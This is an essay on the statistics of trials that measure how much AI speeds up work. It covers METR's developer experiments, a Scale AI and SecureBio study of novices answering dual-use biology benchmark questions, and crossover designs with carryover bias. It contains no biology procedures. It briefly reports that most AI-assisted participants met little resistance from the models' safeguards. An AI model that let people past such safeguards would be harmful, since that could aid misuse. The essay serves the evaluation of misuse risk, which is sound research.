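The design also relies on developers finishing their tasks under the randomly assigned condition. Suppose AI has no effect, and each condition contains five one-hour tasks and five three-hour tasks. If a developer abandons three of the long tasks because AI isn't allowed, the average time for tasks completed without AI falls from 2 hours to 1.57, and AI appears to make people 27% slower. Adjusting for forecasts corrects this if the developer knew in advance which tasks were long, but not if the abandoned ones turned out harder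 than expected. In the 2025 trial, the problem looks minor. Developers ran out of time for seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were 21% slower with AI. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because a task proved too hard, and the researchers found no sign that they dropped tasks because of whether AI was allowed.

The other main assumption is that working on one task does not affect the next. Carryover would violate this assumption. For example, a developer might learn something from the AI on Monday that speeds up unaided work on Tuesday. Carryover is small when tasks are familiar and separate. After five years and about 1,500 contributions to a project, a developer learns little about it from one more bug fix, and the next bug is usually in a different part of the code. But when someone is learning a new subject, the first task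 may teach the method that the second one requires, and no gap between the tasks will undo that learning. Carryover can then seriously bias the estimate, as a trial of AI tutoring discussed later shows.

Switching conditions often and at random also helps. When each task is randomized separately, tasks with and without AI are equally likely to follow earlier AI use, so a fixed benefit carried forward raises both averages by the same amount. A design with only two periods, one with AI and one without, loses this protection because everyone's second period follows the opposite condition. The protection was also incomplete in METR's trial, because developers chose the order of their tasks after learning the assignments. A developer could have saved the tasks without AI for mornings when they felt fresh. None reported doing so, but the researchers could not rule it out.

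Earlier tasks can also affect later ones because developers learn to use the AI. The slowdown was similar when the researchers excluded up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks, so beginners' mistakes with the tool probably explain little of it.

### When developers kept tasks back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and explained why they did not trust them. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

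| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The new estimates are more favorable to AI, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but describes its data as only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

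The main problem was that more developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and the most enthusiastic AI users were probably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they left out tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

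Suppose a developer has 20 tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on 15 of them and 60% on the other five, for an average saving of 22.5%. If the developer withholds those five from the trial, it will estimate a saving of 10%. The remaining tasks are still assigned at random, and the estimate is correct for them. Adding more tasks, or more developers who withhold tasks in the same way, only makes the 10% estimate more precise. Comparing each developer's tasks with and without AI doesn't fix this, because the withheld tasks are missing from both conditions.

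The first trial suggests that developers can recognize the tasks they would want to withhold. They were wrong about AI's average effect but partly right about where it helps, because AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast savings of at least a third. Leaving out such tasks would make AI look less useful than it is, and METR regards its new estimates as a probable lower bound. The size of the bias is uncertain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis from March 2026, found speedups of 5% to 25% for different developers and kinds of task, compared with about 6% overall. Its author reached a speedup of 20% by deliberately choosing values from the high end. This scenario gives some idea of how much a selective sample could miss, but it is not an estimate.

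Selection continued after tasks were randomized, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. This is worse than withholding tasks beforehand, because the completed tasks with and without AI may no longer be alike. Timing tasks had also become difficult. When a developer sets an AI agent to work on one task and turns to another while waiting, it is unclear how long the first one took, and the two tasks are no longer separate.

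### What METR changed

METR listed several options, each with a drawback. Shorter, more intensive trials with better pay should improve compliance, but they cost more per hour and cover less of people's ordinary work. Randomizing whole developers, each using AI for everything or for nothing, would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks. But it would drive away even more of the people who dislike working without AI, and METR notes that it has less statistical power.

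If developers' speeds in the example with 16 people and 15 tasks differed by a standard deviation of 0.3 even after adjusting for forecasts, the formula would give a variance of 0.034 with eight developers in each arm. That is about four times the variance when everyone works in both conditions. If the forecasts accounted for nearly all of the differences in speed between developers, as the first trial suggests they might, the increase in variance would be closer to 30%.

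Surveys avoid the problem of assignment. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents put the figure at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. The first trial gives good reason to doubt these estimates, because its developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group METR (2026) examined, perhaps because they had that result in mind.

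A trial that fixes its tasks in advance measures the time saved on those kinds of task, which can also differ from the gain in value. When AI makes some kinds of work faster, people do more of that work, and METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows that gains on old tasks, on new tasks and in value can then differ widely. This is less of a drawback for misuse research, because the dangerous task is usually specified from the start.

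The newest trial gives everyone the same task instead of using developers' own tasks, and it compares two AI models, with no condition without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

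Participants in the pilot could not hold back tasks and did not have to give up AI, so the two main reasons for selection in the second trial are gone. But the 1.8 is uplift relative to an earlier model, and does not measure how either model compares with working without AI. Using a fixed task also means that METR loses the precision of comparing people with themselves. Someone who has spent eight hours speeding up a script with one model cannot start fresh on it with the other, so differences between participants add to the standard error again.

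## Scale AI and SecureBio's biology study: ten novices in both conditions

A large set of short questions, unlike METR's fixed task, lets each person work in both conditions, answering some questions with AI and others without. The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio used this approach to test whether AI helps novices with biology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported the results in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

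### The questions and the people

Ten people without science backgrounds answered questions from six benchmarks, fixed question sets that developers normally use to test AI models. Over two months, they alternated between conditions, answering one question with the internet alone and the next with access to several models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Every half hour they recorded their best answer so far.

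| Benchmark | Questions | People per question | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 2 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 1 | 4 hours |

These figures imply about 394 final answers, or 39 per person.

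Another 47 people, with science backgrounds and programming experience, worked on four long tasks. Three tasks lasted up to five hours and one lasted up to 13 hours. The researchers randomly assigned each person a task and a condition, so this part of the study was a parallel trial with about 15 people per task.

Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, their mean score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. The exception was the 13-hour virology task, where the mean was 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which probably left less for the AI to add. But with only 15 people split between two arms, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 1.45 standard deviations or more.

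### Odds and accuracy

Across all the benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate. A 2026 commentary, *From Protocol to Pipette*, repeated this claim, rounding the figure to roughly four times.

When accuracy improves, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of accuracies. Going from 5% to 17% multiplies accuracy by 3.4, but the odds of a correct answer rise by more, from 5:95 to 17:83, because wrong answers fall as right ones increase. The gap widens as accuracy increases. If novices had scored 50% without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a score of 81% with it, or 1.6 times the accuracy. On the virology test, AI multiplied accuracy by 5.4 and the odds by 7.1.

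If unaided accuracy is 5%, the interval's limits, odds ratios of 2.63 and 6.87, correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27% with AI.

### The mixed model, term by term

When the same people answer many questions, and more than one person answers each question, analysts often use a mixed model. The one that Zhang and colleagues describe has this form:

**Outcome = average for the benchmark and condition + person effect + (AI × that person's AI effect) + question effect + error**

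The first term gives each benchmark separate averages with and without AI, so the AI can help more with virology than with molecular biology. The person effect, like the skill term in Active Site's pooled model, raises or lowers all of one participant's results. The person-specific AI effect applies only when that participant has AI, and allows some people to gain more from it than others. The question effect shifts everyone's result on one question, so that a hard question does not count against the condition it was answered in. The remaining variation is error. For a yes-or-no outcome, the same terms add up to the log-odds of a yes.

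The model treats the people and questions as samples from larger populations. It estimates how widely effects vary from person to person, rather than ten unrelated person effects, which lets researchers draw conclusions about people outside the study. But ten people are too few to estimate that variation precisely. Even if the researchers knew each person's exact gain from AI, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of gains would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

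The statistical model has no term for differences in how much the AI helps with different questions in the same benchmark. This matters less when each question has only one answer in each condition, because those differences then become part of the error term. It matters more for the long tasks, where 15 people attempted the same task. The long-task results describe four particular tasks, regardless of how many people attempted them.

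### What produced the headline estimate

Zhang and colleagues used the mixed model to analyze how participants wrote and behaved. They found, for example, that answers were about 38 words longer with AI, and that participants expressed more frustration. When they could not fit the model, they dropped the person-specific AI effect or switched to a simpler method. Some of the simpler methods still account for repeated answers from the same person, but the last resort, a penalized regression, has no person effects.

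They do not name the statistical model behind the accuracy estimates of 5% and 17%, writing only that these come "after adjusting for variability," which could mean a similar mixed model or something else. Their description of the data for the mixed model is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. They report keeping only questions with answers from at least five people, and only benchmarks with at least eight such questions. In the table above, no question has answers from more than two people, and the long tasks are too few to qualify, so the rule, applied literally, would have excluded everything.

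The width of the published interval allows a partial check. It implies a standard error of about 0.245 for the log odds ratio. If every answer were independent and the accuracies were 5% and 17%, that precision would require about 940 answers. The ten participants gave about 454, counting about 394 final answers and roughly 60 from the long tasks. Even if all 454 were independent, the interval would have been about 2.1 to 8.3, which is wider than the published one.

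Some possible explanations are innocent. The researchers' count of two people per question might mean two in each condition. The 5% and 17% might be predictions for a typical question, with higher averages overall, which would make the estimate more precise. The analysis might also have included the half-hourly answers, which would be more worrying because a person's guesses at 30 and 60 minutes are often the same.

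Repeated counting does seem to affect another prominent result, that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The percentages reported for that condition all match counts out of 77, so 89.6% would be 69 of 77. Only 57 people took part in the whole study, so some must appear more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark.

### Why 400 answers from ten people are not 400 independent answers

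Suppose ten people each answer 20 questions without AI and 20 with it. Everyone gets two right without AI. With AI, five people get ten right and the other five still get two.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people who benefit | 2 of 20 each | 10 of 20 each | 40 points |
| Five people who do not | 2 of 20 each | 2 of 20 each | 0 points |
| All answers together | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 points |

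An analyst who treats the 400 answers as independent gets a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 28 points. But the analyst has only ten gains, one per novice, of which five are 40 points and five are zero. Their standard deviation is 21 points, so the standard error of the average is 21/√10, or 6.7 points. With the larger multiplier that a sample of ten requires, the interval is 5 to 35 points, about twice as wide. For estimating the average gain among novices, these 400 answers carry about as much information as 135 independent ones.

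More questions would make the mistake worse. If everyone answered ten times as many questions with the same percentages correct, the first interval would shrink to between 18 and 22 points. The second interval would not change, because there would still be only ten people.

The error comes from differences in how much people gain from AI. If people differed only in general ability, and each answered half their questions in each condition, those differences would cancel out when the conditions were compared, which is why the design is efficient. Treating the answers as independent would ignore this and usually make the interval too wide. A model with person effects but no person-specific AI effects would give the right interval in that case, but not in the example above.

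People's gains probably varied. On the molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 0.492, while novices with AI averaged 0.253. When novices miss that much of the available help, the benefit probably depends a lot on who is using the model and how. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers report the variance of individual effects. For this cohort, even a list of the ten individual uplifts would show whether a few participants account for most of the gain.

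### Alternating the conditions by rule

Each of the ten participants looked up their starting condition in a shared spreadsheet, then alternated between the two conditions. They took each new question from the benchmark with the fewest questions completed so far. The researchers adopted this rule to keep the benchmarks progressing together, so that a change partway through the study would not disproportionately affect any one of them.

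Alternating between conditions keeps slow improvement from biasing the comparison much, because each person answers about half the questions in each condition and both conditions run throughout the two months. If someone's accuracy rises steadily by 10 percentage points over 40 questions, it rises about a quarter of a point per question. One condition comes a single question later than the other on average, so the bias is also about a quarter of a point, and it reverses for anyone who starts in the other condition.

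Combining the two rules is riskier. Someone working alone under the fewest-completed rule would go through the six benchmarks in turn. Because six is even, strict alternation would then give that person AI only on the same three benchmarks. Ten people working at once would mostly break up this pattern, but the rules don't prevent some of it from remaining. Participants also knew their next condition before they took a question, so anyone with a choice of questions could save the easier-looking ones for the days without AI.

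Randomizing the order of conditions would make the next condition harder to predict, separate it from the choice of benchmark, and provide a basis for a significance test. Using coin flips to set only the starting conditions would give 1,024 possible assignments for the ten people, whereas randomly choosing which ten of 20 questions each person answers with AI would give 184,756 for one person alone. *Principles and Guidelines* also asks researchers to document the software, the random seed and who carried out the allocation. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls the study a randomized trial, which overstates the design for the ten people who answered most of the questions.

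### A balanced schedule

Balancing the questions across conditions removes another source of noise. If two people answer a question and chance alone decides who has AI, half the time both will be in the same condition, and the question will give no direct comparison between the conditions. This would happen to about 94 of the 188 questions that two people answered. The 18 questions from Humanity's Last Exam could not give a direct comparison under any assignment, because only one person answered each.

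For ten people and 20 questions, researchers could build a schedule like this:

1. Sort the ten people into five pairs, at random or by pre-test score.
2. For each pair, shuffle the 20 questions into a new order.
3. Assign conditions to one member of the pair in blocks of four questions, with two questions in each block using AI, in random order.
4. Give the other member the same questions in the same order, with the conditions reversed.

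The first four questions for two of the pairs might be:

| Participant | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q7, AI | Q12, no AI | Q3, no AI | Q18, AI |
| 2 | Q7, no AI | Q12, AI | Q3, AI | Q18, no AI |
| 3 | Q15, no AI | Q4, no AI | Q7, AI | Q9, AI |
| 4 | Q15, AI | Q4, AI | Q7, no AI | Q9, no AI |

Each person answers ten questions with AI and ten without. Five people answer each question with AI and five without, and the same five-five split holds at every position in the sequence. Differences between people, differences in question difficulty and steady improvement over time therefore cancel out of the average uplift.

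The same method would have worked for the study's 206 questions at almost no extra cost. Each pair could have answered about 41 questions, one member with AI and the other without, giving 412 answers across all pairs.

A shared list of questions increases the risk that participants will discuss them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists this as a problem when participants know each other or work in the same place, because people without AI could get its help indirectly. Most of the participants who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues were staff working in person. They would have less opportunity to discuss a question if both members of a pair worked on it at the same time, in separate rooms.

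### What could carry over

People learn some biology by answering dozens of biology questions. One participant wrote that the AI's clear explanations had improved their understanding a little, while another felt they were finding answers rather than learning principles. People can also learn from working without AI, perhaps more thoroughly. One of the programmers watched a whole video course to understand an algorithm they thought an AI could have explained quickly. The virology test alone had 60 questions, so a fact or technique learned on one might well help with another.

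Search habits could also carry over. A novice who doesn't know the right terms struggles to search, and an AI's answer may supply vocabulary for an unaided search the next day. Participants also get better at using the AI. One noticed that a model looked for the single best answer when the question required every correct one, and would presumably word the next request differently.

On three of the benchmarks, participants had to select all the correct statements from a list. Several described working by elimination, and one compared it to solving logic puzzles. Practice with this format probably helps in both conditions, which makes it mainly a period effect.

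Switching between conditions may also affect motivation. Participants working without AI often wrote that a question would have been much easier with it. The researchers paid them by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, and let them stop once they felt they had made no progress since the last half-hourly check. Someone who misses the AI might give up sooner than someone who never had it, which would exaggerate the uplift.

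Strict alternation makes such effects impossible to isolate. Every question after the first follows one in the other condition, so researchers cannot compare unaided work that follows AI use with unaided work that follows unaided work. In the balanced schedule above, about seven of the 19 transitions in each person's sequence would repeat a condition, which makes that comparison possible.

Zhang and colleagues report no test for order effects, although they tracked how answers changed within each question. They did check whether the arrival of Claude Opus 4 halfway through the study affected the results, and found no significant effect. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends sensitivity checks for both learning and task order. Even with alternation, the researchers could compare uplift in the first and second months, or plot unaided accuracy against the number of questions a person had already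 answered.

Carryover is unlikely to explain the virology result. Unaided novices scored 5.1%, so anything they had learned from earlier AI use could have lowered the measured uplift by at most 5.1 points, from 27.7 to 22.6. Carryover that reduced unaided scores, such as lost motivation, could have exaggerated the uplift by more than that. But experts working without AI averaged only 22.2% on this test, though they had 15 to 30 minutes per question instead of 90. Novices who had never used AI would probably not have reached the 27.7% that these novices scored with it.

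### Ten people and novices in general

Zhang and colleagues write that having each person work in both conditions controls for differences in ability and background knowledge. This is correct for the comparison among these ten people, but it does not make them representative of anyone else, and the same is true of METR's 16 developers. If a tenth of all novices are of a certain type, a random group of ten has a 35% chance of including none of them.

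These ten were not a random sample of novices either. Their degrees were in subjects such as English, film and communications, but one was studying computer science and another was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. One person answering a LAB-Bench question mentioned experience in a wet lab. Scale Labs, the company's research group, notes that some participants in both cohorts had evaluated language models or worked on prompt engineering. People with that background may get more out of a chatbot than most novices would, so the study may overstate the uplift for a typical novice.

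The sample for claims about novices answering biology questions is ten people, because the 47 programmers worked on different tasks. Forty people answering ten questions each would have produced about as many answers and a more precise estimate, and each person would have had less time to learn during the study.

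## An AI tutoring crossover: how carryover biases the estimate

The simplest trial in which everyone works in both conditions is the two-period crossover. Researchers randomly assign half the participants to work with AI first and then without it, and the other half to the reverse order. Because participants switch only once, any carryover from the first period affects their results in the opposite condition. A study in a Harvard physics course shows how changing the topic between periods can limit this problem, although its subject was teaching rather than uplift.

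### The Harvard physics trial

In the fall of 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with classroom teaching in a physics course for life sciences majors. They published the trial in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. According to the Harvard Gazette's article on the preliminary results, *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), 194 students enrolled and had two lessons in consecutive weeks.

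| | Week 1: surface tension | Week 2: fluid flow |
|---|---|---|
| One group | AI tutor at home | Class |
| Other group | Class | AI tutor at home |

The classes were a demanding comparison because students worked through problems together while an instructor gave feedback, a method with a good record in physics teaching. The tutor ran on a GPT model, and Kestin's team had given it the correct solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the result does not show whether students would use the tutor unprompted.

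Students took a short test before and after each lesson. The average score afterwards was 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 in class. The Gazette also reported that gains were about twice as large with the tutor, which implies an average pre-test score near 2.8. The researchers adjusted for the pre-test, a midterm exam and a measure of earlier proficiency in physics. *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), an economics lecturer's commentary on the preprint, quotes their estimate of the tutor's advantage as 0.63 standard deviations.

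Carryover cannot explain the whole result. The first week is a parallel trial, and KQED reported that students with the tutor learned a lot more on both topics. By the formula for a parallel trial, the minimum detectable effect with 194 people is 0.40 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.63 would probably have shown up in the first week alone.

Changing the topic reduced carryover into the second week. If both lessons had covered surface tension, students who had learned it from the tutor would have arrived in class already knowing it, and the class would have been credited for their high scores. Knowing about surface tension helps much less with questions about fluid flow. Some carryover was still possible, because both topics concern liquids and because a student might pick up a habit from the tutor, such as attempting a problem before asking for help.

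The second week's pre-test is a partial check on carryover, because it would show if one group started the week ahead. But students took it after a week in one of the two conditions, and Shi and Ye (2024) warn in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* that adjusting for such a covariate is safe only if the earlier treatment no longer affects it.

The tests measured what students had learned from a lesson, not how well they performed while using the tutor. In an uplift trial, this kind of learning is a problem because the more an AI teaches people in the first period, the better they do without it in the second, and the smaller its uplift appears.

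### Expected scores in each order

Let μ be the average unaided score in the first period and u the true uplift. Let p be the period effect, such as practice, fatigue or a harder second task. Finally, let a be the number of points that a first period with AI adds to scores in the second, and b the number that an unaided first period adds. The expected scores are:

| Order | First period | Second period |
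|---|---|---|
| AI first | μ + u | μ + p + a |
| Unaided first | μ | μ + u + p + b |

For each order, subtract the unaided score from the score with AI:

- AI first: (μ + u) − (μ + p + a) = u − p − a
- Unaided first: (μ + u + p + b) − μ = u + p + b

The crossover estimate is the average of these two differences. The period effect appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. In the Harvard trial, this removed any difference in difficulty between surface tension and fluid flow. The carryover terms do not cancel unless they are equal:

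**Expected estimate = true uplift − (a − b)/2**

The differential carryover is a − b. Suppose the true uplift is 1.5 points, unaided people average 4 points in the first period, and practice adds 0.5 points in the second.

| | Order | Score with AI | Score without AI | Difference | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI work carries over 1.0, unaided work 0.4 | AI first | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 | |
| | Unaided first | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
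| AI work carries over 0.2, unaided work 1.0 | AI first | 5.5 | 4.7 | 0.8 | |
| | Unaided first | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

In the first case, people who start with AI seem to gain nothing from it, because practice and what they learned make up for no longer having it. The trial underestimates the uplift by 0.3 points. In the second case, people learn more from working unaided, so the trial overestimates the uplift by 0.4 points. Adding participants would not reduce either error.

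The period effect cancels only if the two orders count equally. Suppose 40 people start with AI and 20 start without it, and nothing carries over. Averaging the differences of all 60 people gives u − p/3, because the period effect is subtracted for 40 people and added for only 20. With a period effect of 0.5 points, the estimate is 0.17 points too low. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, point out that an ordinary paired t-test has this bias. They recommend a regression with terms for AI, the period and their interaction, and standard errors that treat each person's two scores as a cluster. The estimate is then the AI coefficient plus half the interaction coefficient.

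### Why the two carryovers are rarely equal

*Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) argues that balancing the order of conditions removes carryover bias only if carryover is the same in both directions, which nobody can verify in advance. Researchers still often justify a crossover by saying that they balanced the order.

With AI, the two carryovers can differ even if people learn the same amount in both conditions. Suppose that what people learn in the first period, with or without the chatbot, raises their second-period score by 1 point if they then work alone. The same knowledge might raise their score by only 0.3 points if they then have a chatbot, because the chatbot would have supplied most of it on request. Then a is 1.0, b is 0.3, and the estimate is 0.35 points too low.

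Carryover can also make the estimate too high. Someone who has struggled through a task alone may understand it better than someone who followed a chatbot's instructions, and may then notice more of the chatbot's mistakes. People who lose the AI halfway through the trial may put in less effort, which would lower their unaided scores and inflate the apparent uplift. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the estimate is a lower bound on the uplift, although an underestimate is more likely when the AI explains its answers well and the second task resembles the first.

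### Washout for drugs, scans and skills

Medical researchers deal with carryover by leaving a gap between treatments, called a washout, for the first drug to leave the body. A drug leaves at a known rate, and only about 3% of it remains after five half-lives. If its effect depends on the amount in the blood, a washout of that length makes carryover negligible, and blood tests can confirm that the drug has gone. Senn concluded in *The controversy over the AB/BA design* that adequate washout is the only defense against carryover.

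Researchers can't look up a half-life for knowledge to decide how long the gap between periods should be. StatTools' *Cross Over Trials Explained* notes that an educational intervention may change people more permanently, so its effects can persist through a gap. People do forget some of what they learn, but they forget facts and procedures at different rates, and a brief reminder can bring back much of what seemed lost. A long gap also gives participants time to read about the subject and the developer time to update the AI model. Waiting a day or two is still worthwhile because it reduces fatigue and frustration.

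Radiology lies in between. In many studies of AI for reading scans, the same radiologists read the same images twice, several weeks apart, once with the AI's markings and once without. The main danger is that they will remember particular images, but those memories fade, especially if they read hundreds of other scans in the meantime. Their general skill changes little, because they have years of experience and usually don't learn which of their study readings were correct.

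Suppose a radiologist who read with AI first still recognizes four scans in a hundred and recalls what the AI marked on them. Those four scans get the AI's benefit in both readings, so the measured benefit is 4% too small for the AI-first order. If radiologists who start without AI carry nothing forward, the average over both orders is only 2% too small. Reusing the scans also avoids the differences in difficulty that could arise between two separate sets.

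A misuse trial can't copy this design, because a novice who has worked out a laboratory procedure will not usually forget the whole method in a month, and one remembered method can matter more than four remembered scans. The second period needs a different task, as in the Harvard trial. That task is hard to choose, because tasks similar enough to measure the same skill are also similar enough for learning to carry over. Researchers can at least choose tasks that need different facts and methods, and use pilot participants to check that practice on one does not improve performance on the other.

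### When carryover costs power

A washout period can be unethical as well as ineffective. Shi and Ye discuss a trial in which 247 girls and young women used a monthly ring and a daily pill to prevent HIV, for six months each. Researchers could not ethically leave participants without protection between the two. Someone who had got used to the ring, which needs no daily effort, might find it especially hard to start taking pills. Shi and Ye call this behavioral carryover, because the first treatment's effect persists through people's habits rather than through drug left in the body.

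Their main result is that the direction of the bias depends on the sign of the net carryover, which is a − b in the notation used here, assuming that the true effect is the same in both periods. If a − b is positive, the crossover underestimates the effect, so a one-sided test for a benefit has less power but produces no more false positives than it should. If a − b is negative, the crossover overestimates the effect and the test produces too many false positives.

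In the 60-person example, with a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.6 between a person's two scores, the crossover's standard error is 0.23 points. The table shows a one-sided test with an intended false-positive rate of 2.5%.

| Differential carryover | False positives if AI has no effect | Power if true uplift is 0.65 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (AI work carries over more) | 0.1% | About 40% |
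| 0 | 2.5% | 80% |
| −0.5 (unaided work carries over more) | 19% | About 97% |

Positive carryover is the safer kind in a drug trial because it makes it harder for a company to prove that its drug works. But it can hide a real increase in what people can do, which makes it the more dangerous kind in a misuse trial.

Even so, the crossover may have more power than a parallel trial of the same size. Shi and Ye show that it does if the differential carryover is positive and half of it is less than a certain fraction of the true uplift. That fraction is 41% for a correlation of 0.3, 50% for 0.5 and 61% for 0.7. For a correlation of 0.6, their formula gives 55%, so a positive differential carryover would have to exceed about 1.1 times the true uplift for the parallel trial to have more power.

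In the HIV trial, adherence was 7.6 percentage points higher with the ring in the first period and 8.4 points higher in the second. Because these figures are close, Shi and Ye judged that carryover was unlikely to have changed the result much. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because with 247 participants and a non-negative correlation between periods, the difference between the two figures has a standard error of at least 9 points.

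### Testing for carryover and then choosing

For years, medical statisticians tried to let the data decide whether carryover was a problem. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, describes the method, known as the two-stage procedure:

1. Add up each person's scores from the two periods and compare the totals between the two orders.
2. If the totals do not differ significantly, usually at the 10% level, assume there is no differential carryover and use the crossover estimate.
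3. If they do differ, discard the second period and analyze the first as a parallel trial.

The first step looks sensible because the two groups' expected totals differ only by a − b. Everyone works once in each condition and once in each period, so the expected total is 2μ + u + p + a for people who start with AI and 2μ + u + p + b for the others. When Senn joined a pharmaceutical company in 1987, its programmers had already automated the whole sequence.

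The first step has low power because it adds each person's two scores, which counts stable differences in ability twice, whereas subtracting the scores cancels them. Each total has variance 2σ²(1 + r), so with N/2 people in each order, the estimated differential carryover has variance 8σ²(1 + r)/N. In the 60-person example, its standard error is 0.92 points, four times that of the crossover estimate. Suppose AI work carries over 1.0 points and unaided work 0.4, as in the first case above. The test would detect this difference only about 17% of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 10% when there is no difference.

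Shi (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effects and Power Considerations in Crossover Trials*, reanalyzed data on 253 patients from a headache trial who tried two painkillers, identical except that one contained caffeine. Average relief was 0.6 points higher with caffeine in the first period and 1.6 points higher in the second. The crossover estimate was 1.1. The test for carryover, calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and correlations, gives a p-value of about 0.15. The two-stage procedure would therefore use the crossover estimate, which is nearly twice the first-period estimate, although the data cannot distinguish carryover from chance.

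In 1989, the statistician Peter Freeman (not the Freedman who criticized regression adjustment) showed that the procedure as a whole was worse than its parts, because the carryover test and the first-period estimate use some of the same information. Suppose AI has no effect and nothing carries over, but the people who start with AI happen to score 1.1 points higher in both periods. Their totals are 2.2 points higher, which looks like carryover, so the analyst uses only the first period and finds the AI group ahead by a significant 1.1 points. The rejected crossover estimate would have been zero on average, because it compares people with themselves.

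Senn simulated 1,000 trials of 24 patients with no treatment difference and no carryover. At the 5% level, a test should give about 50 false positives, and the crossover test and the first-period test each came close to that when used alone. The two-stage procedure gave 91. The test for carryover was significant in 99 trials, and the first-period test was also significant in 48 of those, so an analyst who switched to it after detecting carryover would have had nearly a 50% chance of a false positive.

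The procedure also fails when differential carryover is real, because the first test has low power and usually leaves the analyst with the biased estimate. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) reached a similar conclusion about four-period trials. Yet Senn (2022), in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, reported that researchers were still using the two-stage procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

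Better evidence about carryover requires a different design. Ho and Min suggest randomizing people again before the second period, so that some stay in the same condition. Like the balanced schedule for biology questions, this lets researchers compare unaided work after each condition. With 60 people, each of the four sequences would have about 15, and the comparison would have a standard error of 0.73 points, which is too imprecise to correct the estimate. Half the participants could also no longer be compared with themselves. The design makes more sense in a large trial, or across several small trials that use the same tasks.

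### The dispute over survey experiments

Political scientists have recently had a similar argument about survey experiments, many of which show each respondent one version of a question. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) argued in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* that researchers can get much more precise estimates, without changing the effects they find, by measuring the same people more than once, either before and after a treatment or under both versions.

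One of their experiments asked people whether the government should spend more on "welfare" or, in the other version, on "assistance to the poor". Liu and Zhang reanalyzed it with 453 respondents who answered both versions. Using the first period alone, they estimated that the "welfare" wording reduced support by 0.289 points on a three-point scale, with a standard error of 0.070. Using both periods, the estimated reduction was nearly the same, at 0.278 points, but the standard error fell to 0.033. Matching that precision with the first period alone would have taken about 4.5 times as many respondents.

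Later evidence is less favorable. In *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* (2026), Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler repeated six classic experiments with a total of 13,163 people. Effects were consistently smaller when they measured people more than once, although they judged the average difference to be small. Liu and Zhang estimated this difference at roughly 20%.

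Liu and Zhang, at Peking University, accept that these designs are useful but reject a common defense of them, in which researchers test for carryover, find nothing significant, and combine the two periods. They prove that, under conditions typical of surveys, this test has less power than a test of the treatment effect in the first period alone. A trial large enough for a reliable carryover test therefore seldom needs the second period. As an illustration, they created carryover by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who had seen "welfare" first, and the test did not detect it.

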